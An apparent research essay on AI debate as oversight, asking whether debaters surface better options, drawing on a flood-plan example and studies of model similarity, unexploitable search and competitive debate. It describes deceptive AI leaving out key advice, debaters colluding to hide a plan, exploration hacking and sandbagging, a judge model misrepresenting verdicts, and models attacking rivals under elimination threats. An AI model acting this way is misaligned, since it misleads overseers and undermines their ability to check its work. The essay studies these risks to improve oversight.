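The simplest source of options is a fixed list. The council could give both debaters four flood plans and allow no others. If Bob finds nothing better, Alice's proposal is the best on the list. But the council has to come up with the plans itself, and the debate cannot reveal any that the council left out.

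Bob could instead search for a better plan himself, and he has a reason to, because finding one wins him the debate. He might propose paying upstream farmers to let their fields flood. The council could also ask a separate AI system to generate rival plans. It could choose a system that uses a different model from the debaters, or ask for twenty plans with as little in common as possible. The system would need an incentive to search hard, but rewarding it whenever one of its plans beats Alice's would give it the same role as Bob.

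### Letting the AI system choose what to defend

In the usual consultancy experiment, researchers pick one side of a two-answer question at random and the AI system has to argue for it. In *Open consultancy*, a post by the researcher Fabien Roger, the system picks the side. A judge reads its case and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the system's reward is that estimate. After training, the user takes whichever answer the system picks.

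Roger argues that it matters little if the system given this choice might want to mislead people, as long as true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, because the system then earns more by defending the truth. If the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones, assigning sides at random does better than letting the system choose, since it is still right half the time. But anyone who knew the judge was this poor could get the same accuracy by tossing a coin, without consulting an AI system.

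Open consultancy could even beat a debate between assigned sides. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument varies widely and unpredictably. This variation decides the debate, so the judge is right only about half the time. A consultant does best by always choosing the true answer, because it can't predict the variation and the true answer is more convincing on average. Roger calls some of these assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that an argument is just as convincing when the judge sees the opposing one beside it.

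His other example is a question that requires a long calculation. If researchers have already told a debater which side to take, an honest calculation will hurt its case half the time. A consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which side to defend.

In the comments, someone who had worked on debate experiments replied that debaters could have the same freedom. Researchers assign sides to measure how much a judge learns when starting from no information. In real training, the reward for winning should also influence which answer the debater chooses. The trained model would defend the answer it thought most likely to win, against the answer it thought next most likely. Roger agreed that debate would then have the benefits he had described. Another commenter objected that a judge who hears only one side may believe almost anything. A capable writer could argue plausibly that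 √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and only a debate would make the judge choose between the two arguments. Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work worse than debate for very capable systems.

The exchange is about questions with two answers. For the flood plan, open consultancy gives the judge no alternative to compare with the proposal, so when she has to say how likely it is that the pumps are best, she can only compare them with plans she thinks of herself.

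The model's second most likely answer is an easy rival to get, but it may be a poor one. If the most likely answer is the pumps, the second may be the same pumps with a larger generator. The debate would then be about the size of the generator and would leave out the buyout. The council could require the two plans to differ substantially, but somebody would have to define "substantially", and any plan the model never produced would still be missing.

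### How many tries it takes

Suppose a share p of all options beats Alice's proposal, and Bob examines n options at random. Each fails to beat hers with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bob finds a better option with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one option in a million is better, his chances are as follows.

| Options Bob examines | Chance that he finds a better one |
|---|---|
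| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If Bob examines three million random options and finds none better, the judge can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a million are better. But the town has 10²⁰ possible plans, so up to a hundred trillion of them could still be better.

Alice searches too, which makes Bob's task harder. Suppose each of them examines 10,000 random plans and proposes the best one. The best of all 20,000 is equally likely to be Alice's or Bob's, so each wins half the time. This is true for any number of plans, as long as both examine the same number. If Alice wins, her plan is the best of 20,000, but on average about one in 20,000 of the town's plans is still better, which is about 5 × 10¹⁵ plans.

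Alice's win would be more impressive if Bob had searched harder than she had. If he examined ten times as many plans, he would find a better one in 10 cases out of 11. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. They suggest using the same neural network for both. This is a sensible precaution against lies, but giving Bob more time or computing power than Alice would help him find better options.

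### Searches that are neither random nor independent

Real searches are not random, and a good one can be far faster than the table suggests. Suppose a flood plan has 20 steps, and each step adds to the plan's value independently of the others. Bob can take Alice's plan and try the nine alternatives at each step, 180 changes in all. If he keeps the best choice at each step, he finds the best of all 10²⁰ plans.

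This doesn't work if some choices are useful only in combination. New pumps may be worthless until the town also improves its electricity supply, so neither change looks good by itself. There are 15,390 ways to change two steps at once and 831,060 ways to change three. Even if none of the small changes Bob tries improves a plan, one with a different overall design may be much better.

Repeated tries are also not independent. Suppose the buyout comes up, on average, in one of every thousand answers. If the tries were independent, 10,000 of them would almost certainly produce it. But suppose that nine models in ten never produce it, and the tenth produces it once in a hundred tries. The average is still one in a thousand, but someone who picks a model at random and asks it 10,000 times has only a 10% chance of seeing the buyout, because asking again doesn't help with a model that never produces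 it.

### Options that are easy to check but infeasible to find

Bob could not find some options even if he were well informed. Suppose the town has a digital account with enough money to pay for every flood defence it wants, but has lost the password. The password is 12 random letters and digits, and the computer stores only a scrambled version of it. The scrambling uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords, so a computer trying a billion a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all.

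Typing the right password is an option, and it is better than the levee, the pumps or the buyout. If Bob proposed it, the judge could check it in a second, but neither debater can propose it. Because the right password must exist, Bob can prove that Alice's plan is not the best possible one, but he still can't offer anything better.

The 2018 theory avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. A real judge might reasonably say that a password nobody can find is not an available option, so Alice should not lose because of it. But less artificial options can raise the same problem. A new drug or a mathematical proof may be much easier to test than to discover, and nobody knows in advance which discoveries are feasible.

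So even if Bob tries his hardest and the judge makes no mistakes, Alice's win shows at most that Bob could not find a better option. To decide how much weight to give this, the judge needs to know how Bob searched and how his blind spots compare with Alice's.

### Whether AI models think of the same things

Of the recent studies measuring how alike AI models are, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to option generation. It collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, for things like slogans, stories and ideas, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that encourage variety. Another model then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the study measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score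 close to 0.

In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer gave identical mottos when asked to write one for a page about wealth and self-help. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training was similar.

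Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can easily score above 0.7. In the original study's data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original study had reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same request, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but less than the original study suggested. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI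 models.

Their own experiment is more useful for thinking about debate, because it counts ideas. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. There were 36 other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, most of them rare. So the models could produce unusual ideas but seldom did on any one try. An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent answers, and a 95% chance in 300.

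How Bob asks for ideas may matter more than how often he asks. In the same experiment, 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. So a debater that lists many plans before choosing one may find options it would almost never give as a single answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried telling the models to work out what most language models would say and then say something different, which is much like asking for a counterproposal. Under the strongest rewordings, including this one, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Also, rare metaphors, unlike rare flood plans, need not be any better than common ones.

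### Whether they make the same mistakes

Other studies measure shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer:

| Models compared | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
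| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, that is halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

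In the same paper, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. If AI judges also favor plans from similar models, they could underrate new options found by a very different model.

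Shared mistakes also limit what a group of identical models can add. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had errors that correlated at about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Under the standard formula, n copies with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. Using different developers' models may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. These figures apply to averaging forecasts, and a search for options depends less on the average because Bob needs only one copy to think of the buyout.

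Researchers disagree about what the shared mistakes mean. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of the kind used in both multiple-choice studies, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked for this and concluded that difficulty was not important. But Jo and colleagues also show that their correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. They could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity.

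If Alice and Bob both miss the buyout and settle on the pumps, the town loses 25 points of value, whether they missed it because they share a quirk of training or because it was hard to think of. The reason matters when the town decides how to respond. Using a different kind of model might correct a shared quirk, but finding an idea that is hard to think of takes more searching.

None of these studies tested whether a second model finds better plans than the first. The multiple-choice studies supplied every option in advance, and the open-ended studies did not establish which ideas were best. Together, the studies give good reason not to count two copies of a model as two independent searches, but they do not show how many good options a debate would miss.

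### A system that generates, ranks and revises

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), combines a separate generator with debate. A scientist sets a research goal, and several AI agents built on Gemini generate and criticise hypotheses. Another agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through simulated debates, and gives each one a chess-style rating. The system then combines or revises the leading hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament.

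This design avoids one weakness of a single debate, because the search continues after the first comparison and a losing idea can still contribute to a later proposal. The ratings rose as the system computed for longer. But a rating depends only on how the system judges a hypothesis against the others in the tournament, so it can rise even when a much better hypothesis has not been proposed.

The laboratory tests are stronger evidence that the system can find useful ideas. Some of the existing drugs it suggested for a type of leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria matched a research group's then-unpublished result. The drug tests support claims that particular suggestions are good enough. The bacterial test is closer to a test of coverage because there was a known answer to find, but it is only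 one case. Measuring coverage properly would require testing the system on many problems with known good answers that the models could not have seen, and counting how many of those answers it missed.

### What theory guarantees for debaters with limited computing power

Since 2018, theorists have designed debates for debaters with limited computing power. One is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it works for such debaters, but on a narrower class of problems. It can reduce the number of human judgements to one, but the debaters may still have to work through the whole tree of sub-claims. For the town's plans, which form a tree with ten branches at each of 20 levels, that would mean 10²⁰ cases.

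The same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle obfuscated arguments. It covers claims that break down into sub-claims in a way that keeps small errors from overturning the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies.

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol covers the same class of claims, but its guarantee holds for every question, whatever the opponent does. The chance of catching a false claim depends on the claim's sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can change the conclusion. Bob's one-in-four chance in the example about published papers comes from a sensitivity of 4. If the argument has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, his chance of catching the lie is at least 1 in 64 per debate, or about 99% over 300 debates.

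These protocols check yes-or-no claims. They could help a judge decide whether the pumps are better than the levee, if the argument is robust enough. The claim that no plan is better than the pumps is much harder to check. The obvious way to break it down is into one sub-claim for each rival plan, that it is not better than the pumps. If even one sub-claim is false, so is the conclusion.

Li and colleagues calculate that a claim requiring all of its n sub-claims to be true has sensitivity n, though they do not discuss lists of options. For the town's plans, Bob's guaranteed chance of picking the one better plan would be about 1 in 10²⁰, no better than choosing at random. Their lower bound also applies here. If the only way to learn about the plans is to have the judge assess them one by one, a method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98n assessments.

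A weaker claim is easier to check. Suppose Alice says that none of the listed plans is better than hers, but the judge only wants to know whether fewer than 1% are. If at least 1% are better, each random pick gives Bob at least a 1% chance of finding one, and about 460 picks give him at least a 99% chance. This is the same arithmetic as random search. But 1% of the town's plans is 10¹⁸, so the weaker claim could be true even if almost 10¹⁸ plans were better than Alice's.

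Alice could avoid going through the list by proving a limit on what any plan can achieve. The protocols could check such a proof if it is robust to small errors. Their guarantees assume that an honest Alice can find a suitable argument, but the protocols don't show her how to find one or help Bob think of a plan that is missing from the list.

### Delegating the search

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called delegated search, in which one party relies on another to look for options. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider an agent who examines options and proposes one, but whose preferences differ from those of the person in charge. That person cannot see the other options and can only announce in advance which proposals they will accept. The town might tell a contractor who likes expensive projects that it will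 reject any plan worth less than 60.

They show that a well-chosen rule gives the person in charge at least half the value that person could expect from examining the same options directly. The guarantee is useful when the agent has different preferences, but choosing the rule requires knowing how good the options are likely to be. The guarantee also covers only the options the agent examined, so if the contractor never considered a buyout, it does not cover what the town lost by missing one.

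Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) extended the model to several agents. They found that competition can let the person in charge do well without knowing in advance how good the options are likely to be. The benefit depends on what the agents know about one another's options and how closely their preferences match those of the person in charge.

Suppose plans have values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every agent proposes the best plan it finds. An agent who examines nine random plans will find one worth 90 on average. If two agents each examine nine plans, with no overlap, the better of their two proposals will be worth about 95 on average. But if they both examine the same nine, they will propose the same plan, and the average stays at 90.

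## Whether debaters gain by revealing a better plan

Suppose Bob has thought of the buyout. The town benefits only if he mentions it, and the debate does not always give him a reason to.

### What each speaker needs to win

Alice's only safe opening is the buyout (worth 80), but if she opens with the levee (40), Bob can win with the pumps (55) and never mention the buyout. A judge who makes no mistakes gives Bob the same reward for either plan, so Bob's choice may depend on something that doesn't matter to the town, such as which plan takes fewer words to defend.

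Bob may not need a plan of his own. Irving and colleagues expect the behaviour of good but imperfect debaters to depend heavily on how much the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of flaws. If the judge mainly rewards pointing out flaws, Bob can win by showing that the levee will leak.

This matters less over many debates. After losing with the levee, Alice may learn to open with the pumps. Bob can then win only by naming the buyout, and Alice can learn to open with that next. The town should therefore rely on Alice's opening at the end of training, which is the buyout, rather than on the result of the first debate, which is the pumps.

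Bob could still slow this process. Suppose Alice first proposes doing nothing and, after each loss, adopts the plan that beat her. If Bob replies with the buyout, he wins once. If he replies with the levee, then the pumps, then the buyout, he wins three times. Ordinary training gives him no credit in one debate for wins in later ones, so he would need some other reason to plan this far ahead. Irving and colleagues consider debaters that remember past debates and argue that memory doesn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. That is true if Alice already opens with the buyout, but Bob can take advantage of her while she is still learning.

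Alice may also lose what she has learned. Once she always opens with the buyout, Bob gets no practice at answering the levee or the pumps. If he forgets that the buyout beats them, she can go back to the pumps and win for a while. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and one of them starts lying again. Training against opponents saved from earlier stages can sometimes prevent such cycles, though they warn that this isn't guaranteed.

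### A judge who makes random mistakes

A perfect judge gives Bob no extra reward for a bigger improvement, but a judge who makes random mistakes can. Such a judge is more likely to pick the better plan when the gap between the two is large. Suppose Bob's chance of winning is

P(Bob wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/10)),

where d is the value of his plan minus the value of Alice's. This is the logistic function of the gap divided by 10. Two equally good plans each win half the time. The pumps are worth 15 points more than the levee, so they beat it 82% of the time. The buyout is worth 40 points more and beats it 98% of the time.

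| Alice opens with | Bob's chance if he replies with the pumps | Bob's chance if he replies with the buyout |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 92% | 99% |
| Levee | 82% | 98% |
| Pumps | 50% | 92% |
| Buyout | 8% | 50% |

Bob now does better with the buyout whatever Alice proposes. It adds 16 percentage points to his chances when she opens with the levee and 42 when she opens with the pumps.

The noise also helps Alice learn. With a perfect judge, the levee and the pumps both always lose to the buyout, so she can't learn from her reward which of the two is better. With the noisy judge, the levee wins 2% of the time against the buyout and the pumps win 8%. Over enough debates, training can pick up this small difference.

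Bob's advantage from naming the buyout instead of the pumps against the levee first grows and then shrinks as the judge gets noisier. With the 10 in the formula, the advantage is 16 points. It falls to 5 points if the 10 becomes 5, which makes the judge more accurate, and rises to 20 points if the 10 becomes 20. At 100, the judge chooses almost at random, and the advantage is only 6 points.

These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are random each time. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, but they worry about systematic ones, such as favouring arguments that appeal to people's biases or emotions.

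### A good plan that is hard to explain

Suppose the case for the buyout depends on decades of avoided repairs and on what happens to house prices after repeated floods. The judge doesn't fully follow this argument and values the buyout at 50 points instead of 80. The pumps are easy to understand, so the judge values them correctly at 55.

Bob now does better by proposing the pumps than the buyout. Against the levee, the pumps still win 82% of the time, while the buyout seems only 10 points better than the levee and wins 73%. Alice now does better by opening with the pumps too. If she opens with the buyout, Bob can reply with the pumps and win 62% of the time, but if she opens with the pumps, he can do no better than propose them as well, which gives each debater an even chance.

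Training therefore leads both debaters to choose the pumps, even though both know the buyout is better. Using the trained opening answer doesn't help, because Alice has learned to open with the pumps. Neither debater has to lie, since everything they say about the pumps can be true.

More argument can restore the incentive to reveal a better plan if it improves the judge's understanding. If Bob can persuade the judge to credit the buyout with 60 points, its chance of beating the levee rises to 88%, and he once again benefits from naming it. He needs enough time to make the case, and the judge must be able to follow it. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater must convince the judge that an unfamiliar kind of reasoning is sound before using it, which may be impossible.

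Buhl and colleagues identify a similar difficulty in AI research, where some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They suggest that research taste and plans may be especially hard to defend step by step. An experienced engineer may correctly expect a design to cause trouble without being able to prove it. A debater in that position would do better to propose a slightly worse design that it can defend.

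### Paying by the margin

The town could reward the debaters by how much better the winning plan is. If Alice proposes the levee, Bob would receive 15 points for proposing the pumps and 40 for the buyout, and Alice would lose the same amount. This gives Bob a reason to name the buyout rather than the pumps, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Alice also learns how far her plan falls short, since if Bob names the buyout, she loses 40 points with the levee, 25 with the pumps and nothing with the buyout.

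| Judge and reward | Bob's reward for the pumps | Bob's reward for the buyout |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, win or lose | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy judge, win or lose (average) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Perfect judge, margin | 15 | 40 |
| Judge who credits the buyout with 50, margin | 15 | 10 |

In every row, Alice has opened with the levee. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

Rewarding debaters by the margin does not help with the plan that is hard to explain, because the margin is still the judge's estimate. It also encourages exaggeration more. If the judge can be swayed by praise, Bob might get the pumps overrated by 30 points. He would then receive 45 points for the pumps, more than he would for an honest case for the buyout. With a win-or-lose reward, the exaggeration would gain him nothing in that debate, because the pumps would beat the levee anyway.

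One compromise is to reward debaters by their share of several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes per debate. If each vote follows the logistic formula, Bob can expect 82% of the votes with the pumps and 98% with the buyout, so he keeps the incentive that the noise created.

Deciding by majority vote would remove most of Bob's incentive to name the better plan. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes as one way to improve unreliable human judgement. With nine independent judges who follow the same formula, the pumps would beat the levee about 99% of the time, and the buyout would beat it almost always, so Bob would gain only about one percentage point by naming the better plan. A majority vote makes a single verdict more reliable, but it also rewards a sufficient reply almost as much as the best one.

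### Advice that leaves something out

In the flood example, everyone agrees on what makes a plan valuable. *Unexploitable search*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a more general problem. Many tasks have several solutions that would earn about the same reward, and an AI system with a hidden aim could choose whichever one serves that aim. The paper calls this the exploitable search problem.

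The main example is advice on which experiments to run. A deceptive system could give sound advice about the experiments it mentions while consistently leaving out something the researchers have overlooked. Other examples include code that works but leaves an opening for a later attack, and answers whose wording carries a hidden message. One such answer may do little harm, but a system that keeps choosing them could do a lot.

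The visible reward R measures how well an output answers the request, and the hidden reward S measures how well it serves the system's other aim. A system exploits the search if its average R is close to the best that any efficient system could achieve, but uses the remaining freedom to increase S. The overseers know R but may know nothing about S.

One response is to make the system choose randomly among good outputs. Existing training methods can reward variety, but the researchers point out that a system can add variety to a program just by changing the names of its variables, which doesn't make the program any safer. They propose a game instead:

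1. Bob sees the request and secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the rule doesn't label evil.

Suppose the town has decided on a levee and could build it along any of four equally good routes. A contractor secretly owns land on one of them, and Alice always recommends that route. Bob can label it evil and win by proposing another. He only has to know that Alice keeps choosing the same route, not that the contractor owns land there. Her best response is to choose each route a quarter of the time, and Bob's is to label one route at random. He then wins a quarter of the debates, and the contractor can no longer count on the levee being built on that land.

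The researchers show that a similar result holds with unlimited computing power for any set of outputs that either earn the full reward or don't. Alice chooses with equal probability among all the outputs that earn it. To conclude that at least half of her outputs are good, the researchers make what they call the symmetric solutions assumption, that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad output were a good output with a small flaw that could be removed without lowering its visible reward much.

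Real systems can't search every output or learn a separate rule for each one, so the researchers suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe. A language model would label an output evil if the prompt made that output less likely. This would let Bob ignore most trivial differences, such as arbitrary changes to variable names, but it works only if a short description can distinguish the dangerous outputs from the rest. The researchers don't know whether the game works well with limited computing power and data. They propose testing it on a model that has learned to write insecure code, to see whether the model's rate of insecure code returns to normal.

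The game would not make Alice reveal the buyout if the judge undervalued it. It only spreads her choices among outputs with similar scores, and the buyout would score lower than the pumps. The game could help with research advice if the judge gave the same score to advice that mentioned the overlooked problem and advice that didn't. Alice would then have to give the fuller advice some of the time, although the judge might not realise which version was more useful.

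### The objections in the comments

A commenter argued that the research-advice example is a case of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. If a judge compared two answers and only one explained what the researchers had overlooked, that answer should win as long as the judge could recognise the problem. Training can include such comparisons, so a system that leaves the problem out is giving up reward.

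This is the same incentive that makes Bob name the buyout, and it has the same condition. Leaving something out lowers the debater's reward if the judge recognises that the fuller answer is better, but otherwise it may not. The commenter thought debate could deal with many hidden flaws because a person may recognise a flaw once someone points it out. But some flaws might be too subtle for people to recognise even after the best possible explanation. The judge must also be good enough that debaters earn more by pointing out real flaws than by inventing them.

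The researchers replied that two cases go beyond ordinary sandbagging. In one, a model can easily find a harmful solution but can't easily find an explanation that a person would understand. In the other, each step looks harmless, but the steps together cause harm and no judge sees them all. The commenter accepted that such cases might exist but maintained that the original example was still sandbagging. The commenter seems right about the example as originally described, because that description doesn't include the difficulty the researchers added in their reply.

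The same discussion raised a stronger objection to the game. If Bob can use a rule that detects evil outputs, he can presumably also use the opposite rule, which labels all the harmless outputs evil. If Alice always gave harmless answers, she would then lose whenever Bob could produce a harmful answer that scored as well. To protect herself, she might have to give harmful answers half the time, even if she would otherwise never give any.

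The researchers answered that harmful outputs are usually a small share of possible outputs, so choosing evenly among them all would rarely produce a harmful one. They also expected Bob to prefer narrower rules, and argued that spreading Alice's choices would make it hard for her to pursue the same hidden aim across tasks. This reply is more convincing when harm requires many coordinated answers than when one bad answer is enough. The researchers said that preventing every kind of harmful output would require a very strong assumption, which they doubted holds for hidden weaknesses in code.

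The commenter preferred training the system to stay close to what a careful person would write next, which directly discourages unusual outputs. The researchers replied that this would limit systems that are more capable than people and would require a continuing supply of human work. This training might also discourage Alice from naming a good plan that no person would have thought of.

### When both debaters keep quiet

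So far, Bob has wanted the reward. Suppose instead that both debaters have learned to favour pump manufacturers. Alice opens with the pumps, Bob replies with the levee, and neither mentions the buyout. The judge correctly picks the pumps over the levee.

This is collusion, and the zero-sum reward alone does not rule it out. The debaters have opposing rewards, but they may share an aim outside the game. If they are copies of the same model, they may not need to exchange messages, because each can predict what the other will do. Their rewards also add up to the same total whoever wins, so the model's total reward does not fall if both withhold the better plan.

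Training normally works against such an arrangement, because either debater can get more reward by breaking it. Suppose Bob names the buyout in one debate out of 1,000, or about ten times in 10,000 debates. The noisy judge gives him the win against the pumps 92% of the time, so training will make him name it more often. But if he never names it, training has no example to reward. This is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a behaviour during training so that it is never reinforced.

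An observer can't tell whether Bob is keeping quiet about the buyout or has never thought of it. Silence works only if Bob is very consistent, because training can reward even rare lapses. This makes accidental exploration hacking less likely, but a capable model might be able to avoid mentioning the buyout on purpose.

A study described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* suggests that the problem can be hard to remove through training. On Olympiad mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone almost never produced a real gain in underperforming models, which rarely tried correct answers. When the researchers first trained a model to imitate demonstrations from a weaker model, then used reinforcement learning, it recovered between 88% and 99% of its full performance. The demonstrations got it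 to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

Something similar might work for debate. Researchers could first train Bob on examples in which a debater introduces a plan that nobody has mentioned, even if those plans aren't very good. However, the researchers could tell how much performance they had recovered on mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody knows what full performance would be on a flood plan. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* is highly uncertain about how hard it is to prevent sandbagging. It expects training to stop sandbagging easily in some areas and sees little hope in others.

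### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 depends on debaters not holding back good arguments. One danger they describe is a model that withholds a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. They therefore assume that developers will have "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. They say nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees.

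The paper lists several possible ways to detect exploration hacking. One is to generate many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a rough minimum for what the trained model should be able to do. Another is to examine the model's internal workings for signs that training stopped because of poor exploration. The method most relevant to option generation is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

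In the flood example, suppose Alice keeps opening with the pumps. If further training teaches Bob to reply with the buyout, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 8%, which shows that she was not playing well. If her chance stays at 50%, she may have no better opening, or Bob may be unable to find the buyout or may be helping her hide it. Using a different model as Bob would make such collusion less likely.

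Better exploration won't help if the judge scores plans wrongly. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward. If the judge gives the buyout only 50 points, a model that tries every plan will still settle on the pumps.

The safety case also assumes that people's judgements, and the model trained to imitate them, are accurate enough. Buhl and colleagues warn that the imitation judge might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. They hope to rule this out by testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but say the test may not work on a sufficiently capable judge.

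Even an accurate judge could miss some omissions because of the question being debated. In the safety case, a system is honest if its answers are correct, but a research paper can contain no false statements and still leave out a better experiment. Buhl and colleagues would therefore hold debates about the system's actions as well as its papers, asking, for example, whether an action is the right next step. A debater arguing that it isn't has good reason to name a better one. They would also debate the final paper several times and accept it only if it passed every debate. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it won't reveal an experiment that every debater keeps quiet about. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that true but misleading claims might still get through, and suggest unexploitable search as a possible answer.

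### When only the adopted proposal wins

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how AI models behave when told that only one proposal can win. They gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In each round, all four made proposals at the same time after reading everything from the earlier rounds. In the competitive version, the instructions described a zero-sum game that a model could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal. The losers would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. The models were also told that completing the task came first.

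The researchers compared this with an ordinary group debate on difficult search questions, research proposals and short persuasive essays. They measured accuracy on the search questions. For the other tasks, they checked factual claims against search results and gave each answer a factuality score from 0 to 1. Another AI model rated the answers from 0 to 4 for flattery, alarmist language, boasting and attacks on opponents, and the average of these four ratings is the over-competition score.

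| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions, over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals, over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
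| Persuasive essays, over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The models became much more boastful and aggressive when competing, especially on the research proposals and essays, which have no single correct answer and are the tasks most like choosing a plan. On the research proposals, the boasting score rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and the score for attacks on opponents rose from 0.06 to 1.59. A larger group of ten models also competed more on both tasks than the four models had in ordinary debate, with over-competition scores of 0.89 for the research proposals and 0.92 for the essays.

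Competition also affected whether the models stayed on topic, though not consistently. For the persuasive essays, the share of cases in which their answers moved steadily closer to or further from the original topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. Ma and colleagues interpret this rise as the models becoming distracted by the contest. For the research proposals, the share fell from 25.4% to 17.5% in the four-model group.

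A fair judge that scored each round and suggested improvements reduced the boasting and attacks and made the proposals and essays more factual, but accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments may have made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses needed to find a difficult answer. If so, a judge who comments during a debate could make the debaters more civil but less likely to suggest an unusual plan.

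In another version, the models voted on which proposal was worst and eliminated its author. This also reduced over-competition in the proposals, but the votes became more strategic as the group shrank. On the essays, the score for giving opponents bad reviews to protect oneself rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. A debater that helps choose the winner can gain by not mentioning a better plan or by voting against one.

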